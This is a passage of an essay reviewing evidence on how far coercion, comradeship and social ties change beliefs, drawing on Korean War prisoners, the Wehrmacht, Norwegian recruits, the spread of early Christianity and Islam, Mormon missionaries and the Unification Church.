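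Familiar methods of coercion also explain the germ-warfare confessions. Albert Biderman, a sociologist working for the Air Force, studied the airmen who had come home. His *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957) reports that their captors kept them alone, made them stand or sit in one position for long periods, deprived them of sleep, threatened them with death and occasionally granted them favours. Biderman compared these methods with those that police and inquisitors had used for centuries. The airmen withdrew their confessions once they were free. In *March to Calumny* (1963), Biderman argued against Kinkead that American prisoners in Korea had behaved no worse than those in earlier wars.

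People who went through thought reform in China itself were under heavier pressure, often for years. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners and 15 Chinese who had arrived in Hong Kong and published the results in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961). Many of the Westerners had been in prison, where cellmates denounced them day and night, sometimes while they were in chains, until they confessed to spying. Some came out confused about what they had done and what they believed, and a few still defended their captors. Most returned to something like their earlier views within months, although many kept a sense of guilt or a new respect for some Communist ideas. Lifton considered the process powerful and listed eight features of it, including control over all communication and a constant demand for confession. Writers later applied the list to religious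 cults.

Lifton's Chinese interviewees had all left the country, so they were mostly people on whom thought reform had failed, while those who had become contented Communists were still in China. The Westerners are a better test of whether the effect lasted, but they were out of prison and back among people who thought the charges against them absurd. Thought reform seems to have changed their beliefs to some extent for as long as they lived under it.

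### The Chinese prisoners who went to Taiwan

United Nations forces in the same war captured about 21,000 Chinese soldiers, many of them former Nationalists. In *The Hijacked War*, Chang counts 14,342 who later went to Chiang Kai-shek's Taiwan and 7,110 who went back to China. Only two of the 14,342 were from Taiwan. The Nationalist foreign minister told the United Nations that these men had shown that the Chinese people rejected Communism. If he was right, the PLA's conversion of its Nationalist captives had been very shallow.

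Some of the men were Nationalists at heart and took the first chance to rejoin their own side, which is a popular explanation for the prisoners' choice in general. Gao Wenjun, a cadet from Chiang's military academy, told Chang that he had learned to say what his instructors wanted and hated them throughout. But Chang denies that service in the Nationalist army decided a prisoner's choice, because men with similar records chose differently. Of the academy's graduates and students, 51 went to Taiwan, while at least a dozen supported returning to China. The best-known of those who supported returning came from poor families. Gao's family was well off, and the Communists at his school had labelled him a member of the exploiting class. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that the same lessons persuaded some men who stood to gain from the revolution and embittered others whom it attacked.

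The prisoners' choices were also far from free. American, Communist and Nationalist intelligence officers each estimated that about 3,000 committed anti-Communists controlled the rest, although the camps also held more than 7,000 members of the Communist Party and its Youth League. Chang (2016), in *Defectors from "New China"*, explains that men who had deliberately gone over to the enemy took charge of the two main Chinese compounds early on. They controlled where the other prisoners went, beat those who resisted and ran compulsory political instruction. Many of them had been through Communist indoctrination, and they organised their compounds in a similar way. In Chang's account, quoted in the Taipei Times (2022), a prisoner named Lin was shouting slogans when another prisoner, Li, stabbed him in the chest, cut out his heart and showed it to the crowd.

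The US Army was meanwhile running its own programme to turn prisoners into anti-Communists, with some teachers from Taiwan. In April 1952 its officers interviewed about 19,000 Chinese prisoners, and more than 14,000 said they would violently resist being sent home, far more than American officials had expected. By then, prisoners who had joined anti-Communist rallies out of fear also had to worry about what would happen to them in China if anyone reported it. Anti-Communists had tattooed slogans on many prisoners, sometimes by force, which made it even harder to go back.

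Chang attributes the result partly to the success of the American programme, which he says turned prisoners into "avowed anti-Communists". But if only 3,000 were truly committed, some 11,000 of those who went to Taiwan were following them, and we can be sure only that the prisoners said they were anti-Communist. Of the men first listed as refusing to return, 440 later asked to go back to China, 70 of them in the last two days before their release. More might well have asked if they could have done so safely.

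So we cannot tell from the two-thirds who went to Taiwan how many captives the PLA had failed to convert. The third who went home may not all have been converts either, because a man could want to return to his parents without caring for Communism. The prisoners were also a small part of the Chinese army in Korea. About 180,000 Chinese soldiers died there, and units full of former Nationalists kept fighting despite terrible losses. The PLA had made most of its captives into usable soldiers and a minority into believers. It is unclear what the rest thought, and it may not have much affected how they fought.

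### Comradeship in the German army

The American sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz had already argued that soldiers can fight hard without much political conviction. They worked in Allied intelligence and propaganda during the Second World War, and in *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht* (1948) they used interrogations of German prisoners to study why the German army had held together when it was plainly losing. They concluded that the ordinary soldier fought on as long as his squad or section gave him food, protection, affection and the respect of men he knew and did not want to let down. Soldiers tended to desert when they had never fitted into such a group, or when casualties and retreat had broken it up.

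They estimated that committed Nazis made up only about 10 to 15% of the enlisted men, but a larger share of the junior officers and sergeants. These men mattered because they often led the small groups and set an example to others. Allied leaflets attacking Nazi ideas had little effect. Leaflets that promised good treatment and explained how to surrender worked better, particularly on soldiers who had already lost touch with their units.

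This would fit the PLA too. A Party member watched over each small group of soldiers, so loyalty to friends and obedience to the Party called for the same behaviour. A captive placed in such a group might fight bravely for the other men without having any opinion about Marxism.

However, Shils and Janowitz probably underestimated how much belief mattered. In most Allied surveys in 1944, more than half of German prisoners said they trusted Hitler. Shils and Janowitz treated this as a personal attachment to a protector, separate from Nazi doctrine, but a soldier who trusts Hitler to win the war has accepted much of what the regime told him. Their evidence also came mostly from the western front. In *Hitler's Army* (1991), the historian Omer Bartov pointed out that units in the east lost men so fast that few groups of comrades can have lasted long, yet the units kept fighting. He attributed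 this to years of Nazi teaching about the enemy and to savage discipline, under which the army executed at least 13,000 of its own men. Interrogators could not remove one of these causes to see whether the soldiers would still fight.

### Norwegian recruits in mixed rooms

Research in the Norwegian army did isolate the effect of a soldier's companions, though on a milder subject, attitudes toward gender. Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021), in *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, studied 781 male recruits in three battalions in 2014. During eight weeks of basic training, recruits could not leave the base, and each squad of about six trained together and shared a room. Officers used a spreadsheet to assign recruits to squads at random before they arrived, which rules out the self-selection that complicates the evidence from Bennington. Of the 153 squads, 96 had no women, and most of the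 others had two.

The men answered more than 100 questions before training and a similar set near the end. The researchers ran both surveys themselves, promised anonymity and mixed a few questions about gender in with the others. One asked whether same-sex teams perform better. At the end, 52% of men from all-male squads disagreed that they do, and having a woman in the squad raised that share by about 13 percentage points. Having a woman in the squad also raised the share who thought men and women should divide housework equally by 8 points, from 66%. It made men 14 points less likely to say that "feminine" did not fit them at all, though hardly any thought it fitted them well.

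The first of these effects came mostly from men in mixed squads keeping an opinion they would otherwise have lost. Before training, 63% of the men disagreed that single-sex teams perform better. That share fell by 11 points in the all-male squads but hardly changed in the mixed ones, so living in an all-male room also changed minds, though nobody intended it to. If we treat the women's presence as a message, its persuasion rate is about 27%, because 48% of the men in all-male squads did not disagree with the statement at the end. Most of the men behind that rate had kept their opinion rather than adopted a new one.

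Men from mixed squads also went on to army jobs in which 12% of the soldiers were women, compared with 10% for the others. Dahl and colleagues think this mostly reflects what the men asked for, although officers may have thought them better suited to working with women. This difference in jobs makes it less likely that the men had just given polite answers. Their opinion of women as senior commanders did not change, perhaps because nearly all the senior commanders they met were men.

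Six months into service, the differences in attitude had disappeared. Men from the mixed squads were no more likely than the others to favour mixed teams or to accept the word "feminine", and the military had not repeated the question about housework. Support for mixed teams had fallen by another 11 points among men who trained in all-male squads, and had dropped to about the same level among men from mixed squads. Answers to this survey are missing for about half of the men, and the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest lasting effect. But national records of the men's later studies and jobs show no difference either.

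Such effects do not always fade so quickly. In another military study that Dahl and colleagues cite, white students who had been grouped with Black students were more likely to share a room with a Black student the following year. The Norwegian recruits had only eight weeks together. The army then moved each of them to a new squad, whose members no longer shared a room, in a force that was still overwhelmingly male. Unlike Bennington's graduates, who could choose husbands and friends who agreed with them, the recruits could not choose their next companions.

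## Religious growth: early Christianity, Islam in Iran and the Mormons

The Norwegian recruits' new opinions faded after the army moved them to other squads. Religious converts, however, can stay among fellow believers for life and raise their children in the faith, so a religion that recruits slowly may still take over a society eventually. In *The Rise of Christianity* (1996), the American sociologist Rodney Stark showed that early Christianity could have spread through the Roman Empire in three centuries without any mass conversions. Historians had long supposed that it grew by winning over whole crowds, because the Acts of the Apostles describes such scenes and it was hard to see how else a tiny sect could have grown so quickly.

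### Stark's arithmetic

Stark supposed that there were 1,000 Christians in AD 40 and that their number grew by 40% every decade. After n decades it would be

N = 1,000 × 1.4ⁿ

By 350, 31 decades later, this comes to about 34 million. Growth of 40% a decade is 3.4% a year, at which a population doubles about every 21 years. Psephizo's *What will revival look like* gives Stark's table, which sets the totals against an imperial population of 60 million. In rounded figures:

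| Year | Christians | Share of the empire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 1,000 | 0.002% |
| 100 | 7,500 | 0.01% |
| 200 | 218,000 | 0.4% |
| 250 | 1.2 million | 2% |
| 300 | 6.3 million | 10.5% |
| 350 | 33.9 million | 56.5% |

Stark chose the 40% rate because it would take Christianity from a small beginning to about 6 million people in AD 300, a common guess among historians. He did not find it in any ancient record. He also thought the rate was realistic because the Mormon church had grown by an average of 43% a decade over the previous century. The church's growth has slowed since then, and by its own count it grew by 18% between 2010 and 2020.

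Some of the growth would have come from Christians' children. The historian Keith Hopkins (1998), in *Christian Number and Its Implications*, points out that a pre-industrial population is unlikely to grow by more than about 1% a year for long, which leaves about 2.4% for converts. He guesses that the average Christian community in 100 had 70 members, including many children. Such a community could have kept pace with fewer than two converts a year, or somewhat more if members also left. Even at this rate, about two-fifths of the adults at any time would have joined within the previous ten years.

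On these figures, only a small share of non-Christians converted each year. About 180 people converted in the year 100, or one for every 330,000 non-Christians, and about 150,000 in the year 300, or one for every 350. So nearly everyone could have rejected Christianity in any given year, as Mercier would expect, without stopping its growth. Nobody knows how many people had heard the message, so we cannot calculate what share of them it persuaded.

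Hopkins suspects that until about 150 most Christians were Jews or their descendants. Jews already believed in one God, shared much of Christian ethics, and in some cases expected a messiah, so they had less to change than a worshipper of Jupiter. If one in thirty of some 3 million Jews had joined, they and their descendants could have supplied all 100,000 Christians that the curve gives for about 175, even though most Jews would have remained unpersuaded. Hopkins thinks one in thirty is too high, and Sim (2005) argues in *How many Jews became Christian* that very few Jews joined in the first century.

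### How far to trust the curve

The starting number matters less than one might expect, because all of these estimates require only a few recruits a year for every hundred members. Hopkins calls the number arbitrary, and the biblical scholar Bart Ehrman prefers to start with the twenty or so followers who, in the New Testament, first believed that Jesus had risen. The Bart Ehrman Blog's *Playing with the Numbers of Christians* calculates that they would have needed to grow by 56% a decade, or 4.6% a year, to reach 6 million by 312. If there were already 10,000 Christians in AD 40, growth of 2.5% a year would have been enough to reach 6 million by 300.

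The constant rate is harder to defend. Patheos' *How Did Christianity Grow from 20 people to 30 million* quotes Ehrman's suggestion that growth may have been 300% a decade at first, then fallen to about 60% after Paul's death. If it had stayed at 300%, there would have been more than a billion Christians by 160. Stark's rate could not have continued indefinitely either, because it would have made the whole empire Christian before 370.

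Hopkins's curve doesn't support his conclusion that persecution helped Christianity gain members. He points out that Christians increased from about 200,000 to over 6 million in the third century, when emperors began to persecute them systematically. But the curve assumes a constant growth rate, and anything that grows at a constant rate makes its largest gains last. He also cites ancient reports of mass desertions during the persecution under the emperor Decius in 250–251, which count against this conclusion. Archaeology provides better evidence than the curve that there were few Christians before then. The earliest church building that archaeologists can date is a converted house from the middle of the third century, with a hall for 65 to 75 people.

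Stark later found that his curve resembled estimates for Egypt by the historian Roger Bagnall, who had counted Christian names in papyri. The resemblance is some independent support for the curve, although any two steadily rising series look alike.

It is also unclear whom to count as Christian. People who worshipped many gods could try another one without giving up the rest, and Hopkins thinks Christian leaders often counted such visitors as converts. Some people's beliefs were clearer when believing was dangerous. In about 112 Pliny, a Roman governor in northern Asia Minor, ordered accused Christians to pray to the gods, make offerings to the emperor's statue and curse Christ. Some did so and said they had left the faith. He had those who kept saying they were Christians executed. Persecution was only occasional for most of the first three centuries, but the risk of it gave people a reason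 to hide their Christianity and hardly any reason to fake it.

That changed after Constantine adopted Christianity in 312. He gave the church money and privileges, and by the end of the century his successors had banned sacrifices to the old gods. An ambitious official now had good reason to be baptised whatever he thought of the doctrine. On Stark's curve there were 9.4 million Christians in 312, about a sixth of the empire's population, and 34 million in 350, so nearly three-quarters of the 350 total was added after 312. Stark thought that Constantine was responding to Christianity's growth more than causing it. His curve can't settle this, because it assumes the same growth rate before and after 312. The growth before Constantine's conversion is much better evidence of persuasion than the growth after it.

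### Conversion after conquest: Iran

Arab armies had destroyed the Persian state by 651, but most Iranians did not become Muslims for several generations. In *Conversion to Islam in the Medieval Period* (1979), the historian Richard Bulliet estimated the pace of conversion from biographical dictionaries, in which medieval Muslim scholars described notable men and often named several generations of their ancestors. If an entry describes Ahmad, son of Muhammad, son of Ali, son of Rustam, the family probably converted in about Rustam's time, because Rustam is a Persian name and the others are Muslim ones. Bulliet dated each conversion by counting back from dates in the dictionaries, allowing a fixed number of years for each generation, and then added up the conversions by decade.

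The result is an S-shaped curve. As Encyclopaedia Iranica summarises it, few Iranians converted before the Abbasid dynasty overthrew the Umayyads in 750, and conversions increased rapidly afterwards. Bulliet estimates that perhaps a tenth had converted by 750 and a large majority by the early tenth century.

Bulliet's evidence came from families that had converted to Islam and produced someone notable enough for an entry in a biographical dictionary. The curve therefore shows when those families converted, and it would reach 100% even if many other Iranians had kept the country's old religion, Zoroastrianism. The families were also mostly urban. According to *The Long Shadow of Sasanian Christianity*, Bulliet concluded in 2005 that he might need to move his dates by as much as a century to allow for slower conversion in the countryside. He had less evidence for some other countries, such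 as 154 genealogies for Muslim Spain.

The conquerors had little reason to hurry conversion, since they taxed non-Muslims more heavily. At first they lived mostly in garrison towns, so a villager might seldom meet a Muslim. Converts risked breaking with their families and had to find a place in a society that Arabs dominated. Bulliet argued that converting became easier as more people did it, because later converts could join relatives and neighbours who were already Muslims.

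A short formula shows how slow such a process can be. If x is the share of the population that has converted, and converts win over the remaining people at a rate r, the share grows each year by about

r × x × (1 − x)

While x is small, this is nearly the same as Stark's constant growth. If r is 3% a year, a religion takes about 157 years to grow from 0.1% of the population to 10%, and about 146 more to reach 90%. A slow start therefore doesn't imply that the first generations were unusually stubborn. The shape of Bulliet's curve doesn't show why people converted either, since a tax that pressured one family after another into converting could produce the same S-shaped curve.

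### The poll tax in Egypt

Egypt offers better evidence on whether money drove conversion. After conquering it in 641, the Arabs charged every free adult Christian man a yearly poll tax, which he could escape by becoming a Muslim. In *On the Road to Heaven* (2018), the economist Mohamed Saleh calculates that in the two centuries after 750 the tax cost poor and middling workers about 8 to 10% of their wages, and the rich hardly anything. If the tax drove conversion, the poor should have converted more often than the rich, and the remaining Christians, known as Copts, should have become a better-off minority.

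In Egypt's censuses of 1848 and 1868, 33% of employed Coptic men had white-collar jobs, compared with 14% of Muslims, although both groups descend mostly from the same Christian population. Saleh found a similar but smaller gap in papyri from the first three centuries after the Arab conquest. The Copts' advantage is at least partly a selection effect. Poorer Copts were more likely to convert to Islam, so those who stayed Christian would be richer on average even if Christianity made no one richer.

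Saleh also found that in 1200, villages in districts where the early tax had been above average were 15 percentage points less likely to have a Coptic church or monastery. This evidence is weaker, because tax records survive for only 4 of 42 early districts and local officials decided how strictly to collect. To address this, Saleh estimated the tax's effect using each district's distance from the border town where the conquest began, since Arabs tended to settle nearer to it and taxed more strictly where they settled. The results were similar, but Arab settlers would also have given local Christians more Muslim neighbours and patrons, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of the tax from the effect of those relationships.

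A man who became a Muslim to save a few gold coins in tax may not have believed in the religion, but converting still changed his life. Broadstreet's *Identity Taxation* explains that converts had to declare their faith to the Arab authorities, take an Arabic name and become the client of an Arab patron. The law punished leaving Islam with death and treated a Muslim man's children as Muslims. Those children would have grown up with the religion and had no memory of their father's conversion, so they could come to believe sincerely without anyone having argued them into it.

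### Mormon missionaries

Christianity before Constantine had no such help from the state. To explain how it recruited, Stark relied largely on modern religions. He had seen in the early Unification Church that people who joined tended to have closer ties to members than to outsiders. In 1980 he and William Bainbridge published figures on Mormon missionary work in the state of Washington in 1976 and 1977:

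| How the missionaries made contact | Share of contacts who joined |
| --- | --- |
| Knocking on a stranger's door | 0.1% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, but they did not mention who | 7% |
| A Mormon suggested the person, and they said who | 8% |
| A Mormon friend arranged the appointment | 34% |
| They met in the home of a Mormon friend or relative | 50% |

Selection explains at least part of the 500-fold difference in success between conversations on the doorstep and in a friend's living room. The missionaries knocked on the doors of people who had never thought about Mormonism and counted nearly everyone who sent them away. They met people in a Mormon's home only after a member had picked out someone likely to be interested and that person had agreed to come. If Mormon families mentioned their faith to 1,000 friends, 40 agreed to meet the missionaries and 20 of those joined, half of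 the meetings would succeed but only 2% of the friends would convert.

Selection may be only part of the explanation. The Mormon friends may have spent months making their religion attractive, so that much of the persuasion was over before the missionaries arrived. We can't use the figures to separate a friend's influence from the friend's skill in choosing whom to invite.

Other movements also recruit mostly through friends and family. According to *Networks and religion ties that bind* (2014), David Snow and two colleagues found in 1980 that every group they studied except the Hare Krishnas had recruited more than half its members this way, and several had recruited over 90%. In *Extracting Social Scientific Models from Mormon History*, Stark argues that no movement could grow as fast as Mormonism or early Christianity by befriending lonely people, because lonely people have few friends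 to bring in. This seems right as a description of how such movements grow, but it is weaker evidence of how strongly friends persuade each other, since people spend most of their time with friends and relatives and would hear of most things from them first anyway.

Times and Seasons' *The Early Church, Social Networks, and Conversion* (2022) reports that Mormon missionary strategy now favours members' friends and relatives over cold calls, and traces this approach to Stark.

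Yet cold calls can still help a religion grow. Laurence Iannaccone and Stark estimated that a dedicated Jehovah's Witness has about a 95% chance of converting nobody in a year, according to *Long-shot door-to-door evangelism* (2009). At that rate, 100 such Witnesses would make at least five converts a year. This is twice what Stark's early Christians needed, though few congregations consist entirely of people who work that hard, and some converts leave.

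### A randomised trial in the Philippines

In *Randomizing religion* (Bryan, Choi and Karlan, 2021), three economists avoided selection bias by randomly choosing which communities received religious teaching. They worked with International Care Ministries, an evangelical Protestant charity that runs courses for very poor families in the Philippines. The charity recruited 160 pastors, who each chose two mostly Catholic or Protestant communities where they did not already preach. The pastors listed the poorest households in each community, and the charity selected about 30 of them to invite if a course took place there.

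The researchers then randomly divided the 320 communities into four equal groups. The first was offered weekly lessons on Protestant belief and values, health, and earning a living. The second was offered only the religious lessons, the third only the practical ones, and the fourth no course. The course ran for 15 weeks in 2015. In the communities that received practical lessons, 83% of invited households attended at least once, and the average household attended about nine sessions.

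Six months later, interviewers from a separate organisation visited the households without mentioning the charity. Bryan and colleagues also took other steps to avoid polite answers. For example, the interviewers read some people a list of harmless statements and read others the same list plus a religious one, such as having read or listened to the Bible in the past week. People said only how many of the statements were true for them. The difference between the two groups' average counts gave the share for whom the religious statement was true, without revealing anyone's own answer.

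The religious lessons raised religiosity by between 0.08 and 0.13 standard deviations, according to J-PAL's *Belief Systems and Poverty Alleviation in the Philippines*. A rise of 0.1 would move someone from the middle of the scale to above about 54% of people. The effect was small, but there were few unbelievers to convert, since only about 2% of people, with or without the lessons, called themselves "not religious at all". The pastors had also chosen communities where they presumably expected a welcome.

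Thirty months after the course, the difference in religiosity had disappeared. But people who had received the religious lessons were 3.6 percentage points less likely to call themselves Catholic, and more likely to call themselves Protestant. About 70% of people in the communities without a course were Catholic, so roughly one Catholic in twenty had left. Perhaps some had joined a Protestant congregation and stayed for the people after their first enthusiasm wore off. The trial can't confirm this, because the pastor and six volunteers from the pastor's church offered support and encouragement along with the doctrine. The researchers also hadn't planned to test denomination as a main religious outcome, so the result calls for some caution.

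If the result is right, a pastor who invited 30 people to the four months of classes could expect about one of them to leave the Catholic Church. That is a small effect for so much teaching, but a congregation of about 40 would need only one lasting convert a year to grow at the rate Hopkins derived for the early Christians.

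## Joining a cult: the Unification Church

Sun Myung Moon founded the Unification Church in Seoul in 1954. Joining it demanded much more than turning Protestant after the pastor's course, which let a Filipino Catholic keep her work, her home and most of her friends. In the 1970s the church's young Western members, whom outsiders called Moonies, typically lived in communal houses, worked long hours selling flowers and handing out tracts, and let Moon choose their spouses. They believed he was the Messiah. Many parents could think of no explanation except brainwashing. The church is one of the few such groups for which researchers counted how many people came, joined and stayed.

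### The first American converts

*Becoming a World-Saver* (Lofland and Stark, 1965) describes how the church won its first followers in the United States. Rodney Stark, who later did the arithmetic on early Christianity, and Lofland disguised all the names, calling the missionary who brought the message from Korea Miss Lee. She arrived in a university town in the Pacific Northwest in 1959 and gained five committed converts in two years. By mid-1963, when the group had moved to a large West Coast city, there were 21. Lofland and Stark drew on more than a year of observation inside the group and on interviews with converts, their families and people who had shown some interest but gone no further.

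They concluded that a convert had to meet seven conditions, each of which narrowed the pool of candidates. She had felt some strain acutely and for a long time, such as an unhappy marriage or a thwarted ambition. She was used to looking for religious solutions rather than political or psychiatric ones. The ordinary churches had not helped her, and she had come to think of herself as a seeker. She met the group at a turning point, perhaps after moving house or failing an exam. She then grew fond of at least one member, and had nobody close outside the group who might hold her back. Those six conditions were enough to make her profess belief. To put her whole life at the group's disposal, she also had to spend time with committed members every day.

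The early converts were mostly each other's friends. A housewife called Bertha adopted Miss Lee's views first, followed by two neighbours, then the husband of one of them, and then his workmate Elmer. All five professed belief for months without doing much about it. They gave up their money and spare time only after Miss Lee moved into one of their houses.

Several converts became attached to members while they still doubted the doctrine. Miss Lee recalled being happy among Moon's followers in Korea when she "could not agree with the message intellectually". Lester, a graduate student, was still trying to reconcile the teaching with his reason weeks after turning his life over to her. Lofland and Stark write that "final conversion was coming to accept the opinions of one's friends".

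One man who did not join is better evidence for this than the converts are. He was a newly married student who had grown close to Lester and Miss Lee, but his wife was embarrassed by the meetings. One night he rushed in, in tears, and said he was finished with the group, though he still thought its message was probably true. So he left for his wife's sake, and he lost the belief only months later, after he had stopped seeing the people who shared it.

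The evidence for the rest of the model is weaker. Lofland and Stark had full information on only 15 converts. All 15 met every condition, but the conditions are loose, and Lofland and Stark admit that the converts' troubles were much like other people's. Converts also have a reason to remember their old lives as miserable. Snow and Phillips (1980), in *The Lofland-Stark Conversion Model*, compared the model with conversions to a Buddhist movement in America and found good support only for the importance of friendships with members and intensive contact with them. According to Breschel in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society*, Lofland later said he had never meant the model to apply to other movements.

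### From a weekend workshop to full membership

By the 1970s the church's members were approaching strangers in the street instead of relying on neighbours and workmates. They invited them to a centre, and then to a residential workshop, usually for a weekend. Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics, studied the process for *The Making of a Moonie* (1984). She recalls in *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) that the church approached her because it was worried about what another sociologist would say. It took her two years to get her terms, which included independent funding and a list of every British member, so that she could choose interviewees at random. The interviews usually lasted eight hours or more. She also lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time, and gave questionnaires to members, workshop participants and a control group.

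The workshops put a good deal of pressure on guests. According to *Tuna-fishing Messiah*, Sexton's (1984) review of Barker's book in The Spectator, members never left guests alone, gave them no time to think, smothered them with affection and withheld important facts about the church. Barker met with flattery herself when someone in Liverpool told her that she had a beautiful nose.

Barker followed more than a thousand people who had agreed to attend a workshop in the London area in 1979. Sexton reports that 10% joined for more than a week and that 4% were full-time members two years later. *Notes on Brainwashing & ‘Cults’*, a collection of extracts from the research, quotes a slightly lower figure from the same study, with 8% joining for more than a week. It also quotes the economist Laurence Iannaccone, who says that 5% were still full-time members after one year.

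The American psychiatrist Marc Galanter followed 104 people through similar workshops at around the same time and published the results in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980). His subjects could go on from the first two days to a programme lasting three weeks. For every 100 people who started, the two studies give:

| Stage | Barker, London | Galanter, United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
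| Attended the first workshop | 100 | 100 |
| Chose to continue after two days | – | 29 |
| Joined | 8 to 10 | 9 |
| Full-time members after one year | 5 | – |
| Full-time members after two years | 4 | – |

About 25 people therefore attended the church's workshops for each one who was still a full-time member two years later. If none of them would have joined without a workshop, the church's persuasion rate was about 10% for joining and 4% for staying two years. Gosnell's reminder card had a higher persuasion rate, but it was only meant to get people to register to vote.

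These people had also selected themselves by talking to a stranger about religion and then agreeing to spend a weekend with the stranger's friends. According to Iannaccone's summary, fewer than one in 200 of those who visited a church centre were members two years later. If about 40 of Barker's thousand attenders were still members by then, the centres must have had more than 8,000 visitors, so at most about one visitor in eight went on to a workshop. Most people who met a Moonie in the street never visited a centre.

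Galanter's study suggests that people stayed at the workshop because they liked the group and found its doctrine plausible, but that their ties to people outside the group helped decide whether they joined. Those who chose to continue after the first weekend liked the group more and accepted more of its teaching than those who went home. The people who eventually joined were no more convinced, and felt no closer to the group, than those who stayed almost as long and then left, but they had weaker ties to people outside it. Only about nine people joined, so this second comparison could easily be due to chance, but it agrees with what Lofland and Stark had seen.

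The joiners were not obviously odd or weak-minded. Sexton reports that British Moonies resembled the British control group more than they resembled Moonies from America or the rest of Europe, and that no trait strongly marked them as suggestible. When Barker asked people what their ideals had been when they met the church, the answer that best distinguished the joiners was that they had wanted "something" but did not know what. Many came from happy families, unlike the isolated converts of the early 1960s. Galanter's finding about outside ties need not contradict this, because a student from a happy home may still live among people she hardly knows.

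### The dispute over brainwashing

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had studied returned prisoners from the Korean War, was the best-known defender of the brainwashing theory. She treated former cult members and testified for them in court. She argued that cults had developed a second generation of thought reform, which worked better because it used deception, affection and group pressure instead of force. Anti-cult groups told parents that it was almost impossible to resist these methods or undo their effects. Some parents paid "deprogrammers" tens of thousands of dollars to kidnap their adult children and lock them up until they renounced their faith.

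Barker's figures refute that version. Nine in ten people resisted, and most of those who joined had left within two years without anyone kidnapping them. Steven Hassan, a former Moonie who became a critic of the church, recalled that members were pressed to recruit one new person each per month. At that rate, if nobody left, 2,000 members would have become 8 million in a year. Barker (2018, *The Unification Church*) thinks the church probably never had more than a few thousand members in the West, and that people overestimated its size partly because they counted converts more readily than those who left.

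The comparison with Korea doesn't support Singer's view much either. Her critics pointed out that the older research was about prisoners under physical coercion, and that even those prisoners had seldom changed their beliefs. It would be surprising if a weekend of flattery changed people's beliefs when months in a prison camp usually hadn't.

But a low average rate does not show that the pressure had no effect on the few who joined. Some critics also argued that London was a poor test, because the church's camp at Boonville in northern California was more systematic and more successful. In *Brainwashing and the Moonies* (1984), the anthropologist Galanti describes attending a three-day workshop at another Californian camp under a false identity. She expected brainwashing and found none, but was struck by how far the members influenced her by subtler means. Some recruits were still able to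 choose but were deceived about what they were joining. According to Sexton, 18% of American members said they had not realised they were joining Moon's church until after they had joined.

In the 1980s the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. In May 1987 the board responsible for the task force rejected its report, saying it lacked scientific rigour and an even-handed approach. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on whether brainwashing exists. It therefore rejected Singer's evidence without ruling that brainwashing does not exist, although people often cite the decision as such a ruling.

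Both sides had interests in the outcome. Singer earned much of her income from cult cases, and the Unification Church paid for academic conferences, which Barker and other sociologists defended attending. Richardson, in *A critique of brainwashing claims*, argues that talk of brainwashing puts all the blame on the movement, because it lets parents avoid asking why their child left and lets the child avoid defending the decision to join. The witnesses were not neutral either. Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, says that supporters of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on former members who had been deprogrammed, and that those who had left on their own condemned the movements much less. Selection may explain part of that difference, if parents hired deprogrammers mainly when a child was deeply involved, but deprogrammers also taught people to see themselves as victims.

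### The cost of leaving

In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki tried to defend the idea of brainwashing by arguing that it mainly explains why members stay, rather than why they join. In his account, a group isolates a committed member and makes her emotionally dependent on it, until leaving feels unbearable even if she is unhappy. Only a few members need to go through this, so the theory doesn't predict that a weekend workshop will convert many people.

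The number who joined is therefore no evidence against Zablocki, but the number who left is some evidence against him. If membership in general had trapped people, most of Barker's joiners would not have left within two years. Zablocki could reply that they left before the process had gone far. In the table, roughly half of the joiners left in the first year and perhaps a fifth of the rest left in the second, so members did become less likely to leave over time. But this would also happen if the group had no hold on anyone and the least committed left first.

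Barker later found that a large majority of the first cohort of children born to members also left, which is harder for him to explain. They had grown up with the doctrine, and their families were in the church, so they should have had more to lose by leaving than a student who had joined the previous summer. Perhaps the church controlled its children less than its recruits, or perhaps the children found it easier to imagine life outside than their parents had expected.

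Leaving could be hard for ordinary reasons. Someone who had given the church five years might have no savings, no career and a spouse who still believed. Such obstacles can keep a person in a group without any special mental process, much as they keep people in bad marriages. To show that Zablocki's process also keeps people in, a researcher would have to find members who wanted to leave and were practically able to, yet stayed. Former members do describe such periods, but Barker notes that people's accounts of why they joined and left become more selective over time.

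The mass deaths at Jonestown in November 1978 show how much control a group can have over the few who stay. The People's Temple, an American church under Jim Jones, never had more than a few thousand active members. About a thousand of them followed him to a settlement in the jungle of Guyana. After the US congressman Leo Ryan visited, gunmen from the settlement killed him and four others at the airstrip. Within hours Jones and more than 900 followers were dead, most of them from cyanide.

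Even here, belief is only part of the explanation. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and the adults poisoned the babies first. A parent who then drank may have trusted Jones, or may have had nothing left to live for. There were armed guards, and the nearest town was far away. The community had also rehearsed the suicide several times, and nothing had happened to the people who lined up. About fifteen residents had asked to leave with Ryan that day, and others may have wanted to go but not dared to say so. Jones persuaded very few Americans to follow him abroad, but once they were there, he controlled their food, their news and whether they could leave.

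### When a prophecy fails

Many writers have also believed that cult members keep their faith whatever happens, largely because of *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The three psychologists sent observers into a small group around Dorothy Martin, a woman near Chicago who said that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers. According to the book, when neither the flood nor the saucer came, the members who had waited together became more convinced and began to look for converts, which they had hardly done before. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. Members could reduce it by persuading others that they had been right.

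In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that this account is false and that Festinger and his colleagues knew it. On his reading, the group had tried to win converts well before the date, and most members gave up their beliefs soon after it. The observers also influenced the group. They invented psychic experiences to gain admission, and Riecken let the group treat him as a spiritual authority and encouraged Martin at the critical moment. One small group with several observers in the room was never strong evidence for the book's main claim, and after Kelly's work it is hardly evidence at all. Laboratory research on dissonance has to be judged without it.

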